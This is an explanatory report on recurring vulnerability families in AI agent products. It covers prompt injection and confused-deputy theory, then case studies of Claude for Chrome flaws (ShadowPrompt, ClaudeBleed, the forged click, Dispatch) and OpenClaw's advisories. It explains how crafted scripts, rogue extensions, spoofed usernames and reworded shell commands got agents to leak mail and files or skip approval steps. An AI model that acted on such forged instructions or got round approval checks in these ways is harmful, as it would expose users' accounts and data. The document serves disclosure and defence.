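# Recurring vulnerability families in deployed AI agent products

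## What AI agent products are and what counts as a vulnerability in them

An AI agent product is released software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, on a user's behalf. For example, an agent can look up a train, fill in the booking form and pay, while a chatbot only answers questions about train times. These products browse the web, read mail, write and run code, and keep notes from one session to the next. Researchers have repeatedly found the same kinds of security flaw across them.

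In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies released joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, one of the partners, lists a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows as the parts of an agentic AI system. For security purposes, the list should also include the point at which the user gives consent and the ordinary software that connects these parts.

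### The parts of an agent, in an assistant that summarises an inbox

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant is built around a model, a program that takes in text and predicts what text should come next. The model has no direct access to the mailbox. Its only input is its context, which consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever earlier steps have added.

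The context also contains a written description of each available tool, which is the model's only information about it. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as fetching or sending mail. To start the summary, the model produces a short text request for the mail-fetching tool. Ordinary software recognises the request, contacts the mail server with the user's login, and pastes the messages into the context. The model reads them and writes the summary.

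If the user also wanted replies, the model would request the sending tool and the loop would repeat. Many products put an approval step here, where the agent must get the user's consent before it acts. Some products also have a memory. The assistant might save a note that invoices go to a certain colleague, and the software would add that note to the context in later sessions.

The connecting software includes the app or browser extension in which the user types, the code that interprets the model's requests, the stored login credentials, and the links to outside services. Many of those links use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which outside servers offer tools and data to agents. This software can contain the same bugs as any other program. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) separates the risks that agents share with other software, such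 as faulty authentication, from those that come from the embedded model. The CVE AI Working Group drafted guidance on AI flaws and presented it to the CVE Board, which oversees the public list of vulnerabilities. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

The most important steps in the example are when the software pastes the messages into the context and when a tool runs. The first step lets in outside text, which can come from anyone who knows the user's address. In the second, the tool acts with the user's authority, and the mail server receives a valid login that doesn't show who originated the request.

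### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model follows as if its user or developer had written it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the product, for instance into a shop's customer-service assistant. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email processed by an inbox assistant, so the attacker needs no access to the product. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take harmful actions.

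Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older flaw in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database engine treats anything the visitor typed as a plain value. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models cannot be protected in the same way. A model receives one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritise their instructions, or label the outside text, and both make attacks less likely to succeed. David C doubts that anything will eliminate the vulnerability completely.

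The argument is based on how models work, not on a measured failure rate, and its practical advice is to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the inbox assistant would lose its sending tool whenever it opened a stranger's message. That would be much safer, but it would remove much of the reason for having a mail assistant. The same trade-off arises wherever an agent both reads text from strangers and acts for its user.

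### Trust boundaries, origins and confused deputies

The other terms predate language models. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted component, and where the software should check them. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software errors, defines a related term, "control sphere", as the resources and behaviours open to one actor, or to a group under the same restrictions. Vulnerabilities can arise when a product fails to enforce the limits of a sphere or makes them wider than its developers intended. In the inbox assistant, trust boundaries lie between incoming mail and the context, between the model's output and the tools, and between stored notes and the sessions that reuse them.

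A browser's main security boundary is the origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) sets out the rule as an internet standard. Pages from the same origin may interact freely, while the browser restricts their interaction with other origins. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site count as different origins because a network attacker could tamper with the unencrypted one. There is little protection within an origin, since a script there can reach all of the origin's resources. Barth warns that withholding a privilege from one page is ineffective if other pages from the same origin have it.

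Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an attacker's script run inside a trusted site's page with the full authority of the site's origin. It typically happens when a site places a visitor's text in its pages without neutralising any code in it. If a browser assistant acts on any message from its maker's website, an attacker can use a single XSS flaw on that website to send the assistant commands.

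A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the "nearly true" story behind the term. At Tymshare, which rented out computer time, the operators let a compiler write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it, and the compiler overwrote the records.

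Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and some users had good reason to write to that directory. The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and could give only capabilities they already held.

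The inbox assistant is in a similar position, since it has the user's login and reads text from anyone. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because developers can fix the classic kind but not this one. That seems right about the model, but Hardy's remedy took effect when the compiler tried to open a file, so it never depended on the compiler's judgement. An agent's tool requests also pass through ordinary software, where a developer can add a check that applies whatever the model has read.

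### Attack, weakness and vulnerability

Attacks, weaknesses and vulnerabilities are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. An attack is something a person does, such as a stranger sending an email written to make an inbox assistant forward the user's invoices. A weakness is a type of error in design or code. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues weaknesses from general to specific. A vulnerability is one instance of a weakness in a given product, such as version 2 of the inbox assistant. Fixing version 2 removes that vulnerability, but the weakness will reappear in the next product whose developers make the same error.

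MITRE acknowledges that AI attacks are still hard to separate from the weaknesses underlying them. Its *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, published in April 2026, has an entry for prompts built in a way that leaves the model unable to tell outside input from the developer's instructions. The entry gives "prompt injection" as another name for this weakness, although most people use the term for the attack. The choice of label affects where developers look for a fix. Describing the forwarded invoices as a failure to separate instructions from data directs the developer to the model, while describing them as a failure to check authorisation before sending mail directs the developer to the sending tool, where a reliable fix is much easier.

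### How a flaw becomes public

Usually a researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the vendor. Some vendors run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. The researcher keeps the flaw private for an agreed period while the vendor prepares a fix. One or both then publish an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and the affected versions.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. It found that 36% had no public channel for reports, 40% ran a bug bounty, and only 18% mentioned AI risks at all. Ten of the 14 policy entries on prompt injection accepted such reports, but only three of the 11 on jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its own safety rules, did. Google's stated reasons for not accepting jailbreaks were that they affect only the user's own session and may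 be impossible to prevent fully. The counts for prompt injection and jailbreaks are small, but the findings help explain why the public record of agent flaws has gaps.

Many published flaws receive a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE). More than 530 organisations can issue these numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and the vendor of the affected product is often one of them. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the organisation closest to the product gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that organisation declines, or stays silent for 72 hours, another body decides. Several of the rules bear on agents:

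- The fact that a product uses AI cannot by itself settle whether a flaw gets a number.
- Insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities. An agent that ships with its approval step switched off could fall under this rule.
- Evading a detector should not count, unless the vendor claimed that the product would catch that specific pattern. A prompt-injection filter that misses one email would therefore not usually earn a number on its own.

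A CVE entry often comes with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* says that the score measures severity, not risk, so it doesn't indicate how likely an attack is. The score also depends on who assigns it. When a vendor withholds details, NIST's analysts assume the worst, so a 10.0 may reflect only a lack of information. Since April 2026, NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that assigned the CVE number has supplied one (NIST, 2026). As a result, the only score on record for many products is the vendor's rating of its own flaw.

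### Why group vulnerabilities into families

The CVE Program assigns a separate number to each flaw. Products that share the same faulty code get one number, but if two companies make the same mistake in code they wrote separately, each flaw should get its own number, and the numbers don't show that the flaws are related. A vulnerability family is a group of vulnerabilities in different products or versions that are explained by the same missing check.

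Grouping vulnerabilities into families helps testers predict where other products may fail. Once several assistants have turned out to act on instructions in incoming mail, a tester knows what to try first on the next one. A family can also point to a fix broader than a single patch. SQL injection is an encouraging precedent, because broad fixes probably reduced it far more than patching individual sites could have. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010, after which better defaults and methods spread, and the flaw is now rare in websites.

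Some evidence suggests that flaws in AI software recur. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 security advisories from the code-hosting site GitHub that mention language-model components. The most common weaknesses were old ones, with code injection appearing 24 times and cross-site scripting 19, and the researchers found no new type of coding error specific to language models. That finding is limited because the advisories' labels describe defects in code, and no field records whether a model had any part in the attack. When the researchers read 100 of the advisories closely, using a list of AI risks from the security foundation OWASP, they judged that 18% involved prompt injection and 20% involved excessive autonomy or permissions, which the original labels had not captured.

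The seven cases that follow are disclosed findings, and most are researchers' demonstrations rather than crimes. This is typical of vulnerabilities. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Robert Hansen of the company Rude Evidence pointed out that the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number attackers actually use. A demonstration shows that someone could exploit the flaw in the version the researchers tested. Finding out whether anyone did so against real users requires other evidence, such as the vendor's logs.

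## Claude for Chrome: three flaws in one message channel

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic, which calls it Claude in Chrome. It opens Claude in a panel beside the current web page. Claude can then read pages, click, type and fill in forms on sites where the user is logged in. In March 2026, the security company Koi put the number of users at more than three million.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, three security companies reported flaws in how Anthropic's website, claude.ai, could start tasks in the Claude for Chrome extension. Chrome keeps web pages and extensions apart, but developers can list sites whose pages may send messages to their extension. Anthropic used such a channel to demonstrate the product to new users. The website sent a prompt, and the extension passed it to Claude as if the user had typed it.

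The extension therefore needed evidence that a message came from the user, or at least from Anthropic. That evidence was an address ending in claude.ai in ShadowPrompt, the exact address claude.ai in ClaudeBleed, and a click on a claude.ai page in the forged-click finding. Attackers could supply all three. The three companies behind these accounts also sell security products, so it matters how much of each account someone else has confirmed.

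### ShadowPrompt

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, found that the extension accepted prompts from any subdomain of claude.ai, even though browsers treat a subdomain as a separate origin. A subdomain is an address with an extra name in front of the main one, as in mail.example.com.

One of the subdomains hosted a CAPTCHA, a test to distinguish people from bots, made by another company, Arkose Labs. An old version was still online, and it had an XSS flaw that the current version lacked. The old version accepted data without checking which website sent it, then displayed some of that data without neutralising any code in it, so any website could run a script on the subdomain.

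The XSS flaw by itself gave an attacker control of a page that displayed CAPTCHAs, which probably held little worth stealing. The extension's loose rule was harmless as long as no attacker could run a script on one of the subdomains. Combined, the flaws let a hostile website send commands to the assistant of anyone who visited it, without a click, and the attacker could hide the whole exchange. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, points out that third-party code on a subdomain inherits the trust given to the domain, as do old versions that nobody has deleted.

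The damage from XSS is normally confined to the site with the flaw, but here a script on a site of little value could direct an agent that was logged in to the user's other accounts. Koi's demonstration obtained a lasting access token for a Google account, which gave access to Gmail, Drive and contacts without a password. According to Koi, an attacker could also have exported the user's conversations with Claude or sent email in the user's name.

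In ShadowPrompt, the extension presented the injected text to the model as the user's own request. A hostile email, by contrast, reaches an inbox assistant as fetched content, so the model or a filter has some chance of treating it with suspicion. Even a model that never obeyed instructions in web pages would have had no reason to refuse the ShadowPrompt text on that ground. David C's doubts about ever eliminating prompt injection don't apply to this flaw, because the mistake was in ordinary code that Anthropic could correct.

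The user only had to visit a hostile page for the attack to work. Koi reports that no permission prompt appeared but does not say which permission setting its demonstration used. A few months later, the security company LayerX found that the extension asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending email. It is therefore unclear how well the approval step would have protected a user who had left it on at the time of Koi's test.

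Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025 through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. The Hacker News, a security news site, gives the date as 27 December, when Anthropic confirmed the report. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic released a version of the extension (1.0.41, according to The Hacker News) that accepted messages only from the exact claude.ai origin. Koi tested it three days later and found that the attack no longer worked.

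Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because the CAPTCHA flaw still exposed people with older versions of the extension. Koi then reported that flaw to Arkose Labs, which fixed it on 19 February. Koi confirmed both fixes on 24 February and published its findings in March.

The January fix protected everyone who updated the extension against scripts running on any subdomain. The February fix also protected people who had not updated, but only against this particular XSS flaw. Copies older than 1.0.41 would still trust any subdomain where an attacker could run a script. Updated copies still accepted prompts from any script on claude.ai itself.

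### ClaudeBleed

Browser extensions can add their own scripts to a website's pages, which is how ad blockers change what a page displays. LayerX found in April 2026 that the Claude extension checked the origin of a message but could not identify which script on the page had sent it. A script that another extension had added to claude.ai could therefore send Claude any prompt. The January repair could not prevent this because the script ran inside the one origin that the Claude extension still trusted.

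ShadowPrompt needed only a visit to a hostile page, but this attack required the victim to have a rogue extension installed already. LayerX's test extension requested no special permissions, which the company argues would have helped it pass a review. LayerX used it to make Claude share a Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email and take source code from a private GitHub repository. In another test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

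Weizman accepts in *ThisBash Escape*, a write-up of a related flaw for the company Forever Security, that a malicious extension can read sensitive pages and act through the user's logins. How much ClaudeBleed added depends on what the rogue extension could do without Claude. An extension that could run only on claude.ai gained a great deal, because Claude could open Gmail for it, while one with access to every website gained relatively little, since it could already read the user's mail.

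LayerX calls Claude a confused deputy, and the comparison with Hardy's compiler is apt. Claude had the user's authority over mail and files, and the extension could not distinguish the user's requests to use that authority from anyone else's. LayerX also found the approval step unreliable because it did not tie the user's consent to a particular action.

LayerX reported the flaw in version 1.0.69 on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that the report duplicated an earlier one, and that a coming release would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. Version 1.0.70 followed on 6 May. According to LayerX, Anthropic had left that part in place and added an approval step in the side panel. Claude now had to ask before moving to another page, interacting with a page or summarising its content.

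The new approval step helped people on the default setting, "Ask before acting", because the side panel runs separately from the web page and a script on the page cannot click its buttons. It had no effect for people who had chosen "Act without asking", which lets Claude work without pausing for consent. LayerX also found that an attacker could start a session without the approval step even when the user had kept the default. SecurityWeek also called the fix partial, though its report drew on LayerX's account.

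LayerX recommended that Anthropic authenticate message senders, accept only named extensions, and make each approval valid for one action and one use. Authentication would need careful design, because a rogue script on claude.ai can access any secrets the page holds. Removing the message receiver, as Anthropic had first announced, would have closed this route more simply, but the website could then no longer have started the demonstration this way.

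### The forged click

Later in May, Anthropic's restrictions on the channel were tighter. When Manifold Security tested version 1.0.72, the website could no longer write prompts for Claude and could only choose from nine tasks whose text Anthropic had built into the extension. According to The Hacker News, three are practice tasks for new users, three work with DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar.

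The restriction removed the most dangerous part of ClaudeBleed. A rogue extension could no longer use this route to tell Claude to send a particular file to a particular stranger. It could still start any of the nine tasks, though, because Claude's extension treated a click on the claude.ai page as the user's decision. Ax Sharma, a researcher at Manifold, found that Claude's extension did not check whether the click came from a person or a script.

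The attack again required a rogue extension that could run a script on claude.ai. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that Anthropic's fix restricted which tasks outsiders could request, but not who could request them. This reduces the damage an attacker can do, but it doesn't protect the user from an unwanted task that is on the list of permitted tasks.

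Some of those tasks could take actions as well as read data. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* describes one that finds promotional messages in the user's inbox and clicks their unsubscribe links, and another that changes sales records in Salesforce. Manifold showed that a forged click could start the tasks. The Hacker News does not describe a way for the attacker to receive what Claude read, so the demonstrated harm was narrower than in ClaudeBleed.

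With "Ask before acting" on, the forged task still stopped at an approval box before Claude read anything, but with "Act without asking" on, it ran without approval. Manifold, which found the flaw, gave it a CVSS score of 7.7 (high) with the approval step and 9.6 (critical) without it. The Hacker News found no CVE number for the flaw and no advisory from Anthropic as of 14 July.

Manifold also reported that the side panel could start with its approval checks off without asking for the user's consent. A warning appeared only after the session had begun. Only the extension itself could open the panel this way, so an outsider could not exploit this weakness on its own. Manifold was concerned that another flaw might let outsiders do the same, and a forged task could then run silently even for someone on the default setting.

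Manifold reported both issues on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports. It closed the side panel report as "informative", meaning that it accepted the report as information but did not treat the issue as a flaw to fix. Anthropic argued that the extension skipped the checks only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. That is a reasonable description of how the feature should work. But a few weeks earlier, LayerX had reported that an outsider could start a session without approvals in version 1.0.70, so there was good reason to add a check at that point.

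Anthropic closed the forged-click report because it was already tracking the broader problem under ClaudeBleed. According to The Hacker News, the company told Manifold that the earlier report "remains open pending a complete fix". This also supports LayerX's account, since it suggests that Anthropic did not regard its May repair as complete. Yet Anthropic had marked its internal report on the problem as resolved before 9 June.

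On 7 July, Manifold examined version 1.0.80, eight releases after the one it had first tested, and found the relevant code unchanged. The Hacker News downloaded the same version, checked all 90 of its script files and confirmed that both weaknesses remained. Evidence about whether the flaws were fixed is therefore better corroborated for the July finding than for the other two, because it doesn't come only from the company that reported it.

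Vendors normally close duplicate reports, which saves them from tracking the same repair several times, but here it also made progress hard to follow. LayerX and Manifold each had their report closed in favour of another that they could not inspect. The Hacker News noted that people outside Anthropic could not tell whether "resolved" meant that a repair was coming or that the company had accepted the remaining risk.

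Both of Manifold's findings reproduced under Opus, Sonnet and Fable, the three models The Hacker News names, as one would expect, because the extension accepts the click before the model is involved. Manifold classified the forged click as indirect prompt injection under OWASP's list of AI risks. The label fits awkwardly, since Anthropic wrote the prompt and the attacker only chose when to start it. Training a model to resist hostile text would not stop the extension from accepting forged clicks.

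### Anthropic's changes after July

Anthropic made the extension generally available on paid plans on 26 August 2026. Its announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, describes stronger defences against prompt injection but does not mention ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed or the forged click. Borah, of the security company Akto, wrote in September that ClaudeBleed was closed, but the article does not name a release that completed the fix. It describes version 1.0.70 as a partial fix that researchers bypassed within a day. Neither document establishes whether any release after 1.0.80 checks who made the click.

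The approval settings have changed, though. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, "Ask before acting" is now "Manually approve", and "Act without asking" is now "Skip all approvals". Between them is a new setting, "Automatically approve", in which Claude reviews each action, blocks those it judges unsafe, and pauses for the user only when necessary.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the automatic setting is the default when the side panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The panel works this way on the Max, Ultra and Team plans, with the Pro plan to follow. In July, a person on the default setting had to approve a forged task before Claude could read any mail, but for many users the default is now an automated check.

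That check may work less well against forged requests than against hidden instructions. According to Anthropic's announcement, a classifier, a separate program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, compares each planned action with what the user asked for. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page and hidden text on the page tells Claude to forward the user's mail. Forwarding mail doesn't match the request, so the classifier should block it. But if an attacker forges the request itself, reading the user's mail may match that request, and the classifier might allow it.

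Anthropic's published tests do not establish how the classifier would handle such a case. The company also screens for signs of data theft, which might stop some of the actions LayerX demonstrated. Some steps require the user's explicit permission in every mode, including granting authorisations and entering sensitive information into websites, but the permissions guide does not list reading email among them.

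Anthropic reports clear progress against hidden instructions. Professional testers wrote a set of strong attacks. Without further safeguards, 17.6% of those that reached the model succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Claude Opus 5. With the classifier and a separate screen for web content, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. These figures measure resistance to hostile text in material that Claude reads. In all three disclosures, the extension instead failed to recognise a false user, which the figures don't measure.

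Anthropic's safety page likewise names hidden instructions in web content as the biggest risk and does not warn users about other extensions. In July, The Hacker News and Malwarebytes advised users to turn off "Act without asking" and review any extension that could run on claude.ai. Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. This would also limit what a forged request could reach, but users would lose some of the convenience of an assistant that shares their logins.

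### Later findings about the same trust

Forever Security reported in September that a single extension could reach the AI assistants in five products, including Claude in Chrome, Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that each product has a browser component that carries out instructions from one trusted web page. The researchers' extension took control of that page. The extension needed two common permissions, whereas LayerX's had needed none.

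In Claude in Chrome, the extension could direct the agent but could not read local files or turn on the camera, as was possible in Google Chrome. Google had fixed its flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge on 2 July. Both flaws have CVE numbers, with scores of 8.8 for Chrome and 4.2 for Edge. The Claude finding earned a $600 bounty but no CVE number, and the evidence for it is Forever Security's own account.

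In November, Forever Security described a more serious consequence in another Anthropic feature. Dispatch lets a user send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an application that can run commands on the user's computer. Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. A rogue extension that controlled that page could therefore command the desktop application as if it were the user. Approval requests appeared on the same page, so they provided no independent check. In Forever Security's test, Claude installed software that opened the computer's calculator, harmlessly showing that the researchers' code had run outside the browser.

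The failed trust decision closely resembles the one in ClaudeBleed. A signed-in session on the website does not prove that the user authorised a particular command. Weizman argues that other Claude features rest on the same assumption, but the write-up includes no tests of them.

Forever Security had reported the Dispatch flaw on 14 May, a week before Manifold's report. Anthropic accepted it as valid on 19 May and closed it as a duplicate of an issue it had found internally. On 13 October, the company told the researchers it would retire Dispatch and was aiming to do so by the end of that month. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reported on 6 November that Anthropic had closed the feature to new users but let some existing users keep it. The researchers said that week that the flaw was still exploitable and reported no attacks on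 real users.

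## OpenClaw: 470 advisories against one agent framework

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. In that respect it resembles Anthropic's Dispatch. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. The following January, he renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, then OpenClaw within three days. By 26 August 2026 it had about 388,000 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

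OpenClaw's code is public and its maintainers publish advisories, so researchers can study its flaws in bulk. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu of Texas A&M University sorted 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026. They recorded which part of OpenClaw contained each flaw and which stages of an attack that part could be used for.

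### Where the flaws were

Suppose a user asks OpenClaw over Telegram to tidy a downloads folder. A channel adapter, the code that connects OpenClaw to Telegram, checks whether the sender is on the owner's allowlist. It then passes the message to the gateway, a server on the user's computer through which the other parts communicate. The agent software adds the earlier conversation and the instructions of any installed skills (add-ons from other developers) and gives everything to the model.

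When the model requests a command, the tool-dispatch code passes the request to a command policy, which compares it with the commands the owner has approved. The command then runs either in a container, isolated from the rest of the computer, or directly on the machine.

| Part of OpenClaw | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connection | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Chat-channel input | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
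| Command policy | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Model context | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 (0.6%) |
| Link to the model provider | 0 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 (0.2%) |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The gateway has the most advisories and the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 high. An attacker who controls it can reach every part that communicates through it. Only 11 advisories concern the model's context.

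The order of the groups changed between the February and April counts. The command policy was the largest group in February and gained another 31 advisories by April, but the gateway and the chat channels each more than tripled. A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories up to 16 February, another 150 followed in the rest of that month, and 247 came from March to mid-April. Each group's share therefore depends partly on which parts researchers were examining at the time.

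The study divides an attack into six stages: initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. Five come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers added context manipulation, in which an attacker changes what the model reads so that the model itself requests the harmful action. Flaws in the chat channels help an attacker at the first two stages, and flaws in the gateway help at the next three.

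The researchers marked the stages at which an attacker could use each part of the framework, but did not count advisories by stage. Some marks are closer to predictions than findings. For example, communication between agents is marked at all six stages but has only one advisory.

### Treating a local connection as the owner's

By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The developers relaxed several checks for these local connections because the owner's tools connect this way. But the owner's web browser also runs on that computer, and it runs code from any site the owner visits.

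CVE-2026-25253 was an early example of a vulnerability that let attacks cross this boundary through the browser. OpenClaw's control page, a web page for managing the agent, stored an access token for the gateway. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the page accepted a gateway address from a link without checking it, then automatically connected and sent the token. An attacker could use a crafted link to obtain the token and gain enough control of the gateway to run code on the user's machine.

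Keeping the gateway off the internet did not prevent the attack, because the user's browser made the outgoing connection. The advisory gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8 (high). In version 2026.1.29, the maintainers changed the control page so that users must confirm any new gateway address.

The agent's own tools lacked the same check. That flaw has a separate number and a score of 7.6 (CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26322*), and it needed its own fix. Weakness labels do not reliably connect such cases either. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) labels the control-page flaw CWE-669, while GitHub's advisory labels it CWE-668.

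Later in February, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) described a flaw that depended more directly on trust in local connections. Browsers let any website open the type of connection the gateway uses, even to a program on the visitor's own computer. The gateway did not limit password guesses from local connections, and it approved new devices from them without asking the user. A hostile website could therefore guess a weak password and take over the agent. Users who protected the gateway with a long random token instead of a password were probably much safer, since such a token is impractical to guess.

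Oasis sells software for controlling agents' access, but the public record supports its account. NVD's *CVE-2026-32025* describes the same password guessing from a web page and scores it 7.5 (high). Kodem's *CVE-2026-32025* reproduces the project's description of the fix. OpenClaw now checks the web origin of browser connections, a check that was too loose in Claude for Chrome. It also limits failed logins from local connections and no longer silently approves devices that connect through a browser, unless they use its own control page. Oasis says the maintainers produced the fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours.

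That fix covered browsers, but local connections kept other privileges. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-fqw4-mph7-2vr8* (27 March 2026) describes how a device with read-only permission could gain administrator rights without the owner's approval by reconnecting locally.

### ClawBleed and ClawJacked

The nicknames for these flaws are unreliable, and neither NVD entry uses one. The Hacker News reports that Oasis coined "ClawJacked" for the password-guessing flaw. The advisory for CVE-2026-32025 credits a reporter with an Oasis username, and the fixed version it lists matches the one Oasis gives, so ClawJacked is CVE-2026-32025. The security company Aviatrix uses "ClawBleed" for CVE-2026-25253, the flaw that leaked the token.

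*ASTELD* (Li, Shu et al., 2026) attaches both nicknames to CVE-2026-25253 and describes the password guessing under that number. This confusion could leave users exposed, because version 2026.1.29 fixed the leaked token but password guessing remained possible until version 2026.2.25. The CVE number and the fixed version are safer guides than the nicknames. ClawBleed is also unrelated to ClaudeBleed, a flaw in Claude for Chrome.

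### Recognising people by names they can change

Each channel adapter must check whether a message comes from someone the owner has approved. Chat services typically give each account a permanent identifier and a name that the account holder can change. In 13 of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot, OpenClaw's adapters accepted a match on the name.

On Nextcloud Talk, a user could take an approved person's display name and give the agent instructions. Telegram usernames are unique, but people can give them up, and whoever claimed an abandoned name would also get its place on the allowlist. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28480* (2026) covers the Telegram flaw, which the maintainers fixed in version 2026.2.14. As of 9 March, CISA's assessment in that record listed no exploitation.

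The developers had deliberately accepted names as a convenience, and one of the project's automated tests confirmed that a message from an approved Telegram username would get through. The test passed because the feature, though unsafe, worked as intended. The maintainers kept the test but reversed its expected result. They also wrote a tool to replace usernames in existing allowlists with permanent numeric IDs, so that the fix wouldn't lock out people whom owners had approved.

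Suwansathit and colleagues trace the repetition to the lack of a shared identity check. OpenClaw supported 15 chat services, and each adapter had its own code for identifying senders. The researchers argue that one shared function would have prevented all 13 flaws, but this is true only if that function used the permanent identifier. Otherwise, every adapter would have had the flaw, though a single repair would have fixed them all.

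The study's overview attributes the channel advisories in general to changeable names, but its breakdown puts 22 of the 35 in other groups. In 10 of those 22, adapters did not properly check that a message came from the chat service. In the other 12, they leaked credentials or other information, or let untrusted content through to the agent. The detailed analysis of causes uses these February figures, so it does not show how many of the 119 channel advisories in the April count involved changeable names.

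### Judging a command by its wording

The command policy checks a requested command as text before the shell, the program that runs commands, interprets it. The shell may interpret the text differently, so it can carry out a different action from the one the policy approved.

Between 22 and 24 February, OpenClaw's maintainers fixed three flaws of this kind:

- The policy and the shell disagreed about how to read a line break, so the policy could miss a second command hidden inside the first.
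- The owner's approval applied to a program that can act as many different tools, so approving one use also approved the others.
- The policy blocked a dangerous option by its full name, but the program also accepted abbreviations.

GitLab's advisory list includes a related case, in which OpenClaw checked a command before the shell had expanded it into its final form.

The maintainers treated the three flaws as separate bugs, but all of them came from checking a command's spelling when the owner had meant to approve an action. Forbidding more spellings would help only until someone found one that the list missed. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend refusing any command that the policy cannot interpret, or starting approved programs directly without a shell. Starting programs directly prevents the policy and the shell from interpreting a command differently, but the agent would lose shell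 features such as passing one program's output to another. Coding tools that rely on lists of approved commands have the same problem.

### Separate checks in every layer

The study's main finding is that OpenClaw had no central check on what to trust. Each component made its own decision, and so did many individual calls between components. Sometimes there was no check. For example, OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker, the software that runs the containers, without checking them, so a malicious plugin or an altered settings file could turn off the isolation. The maintainers' fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, because there was almost no existing checking code to correct.

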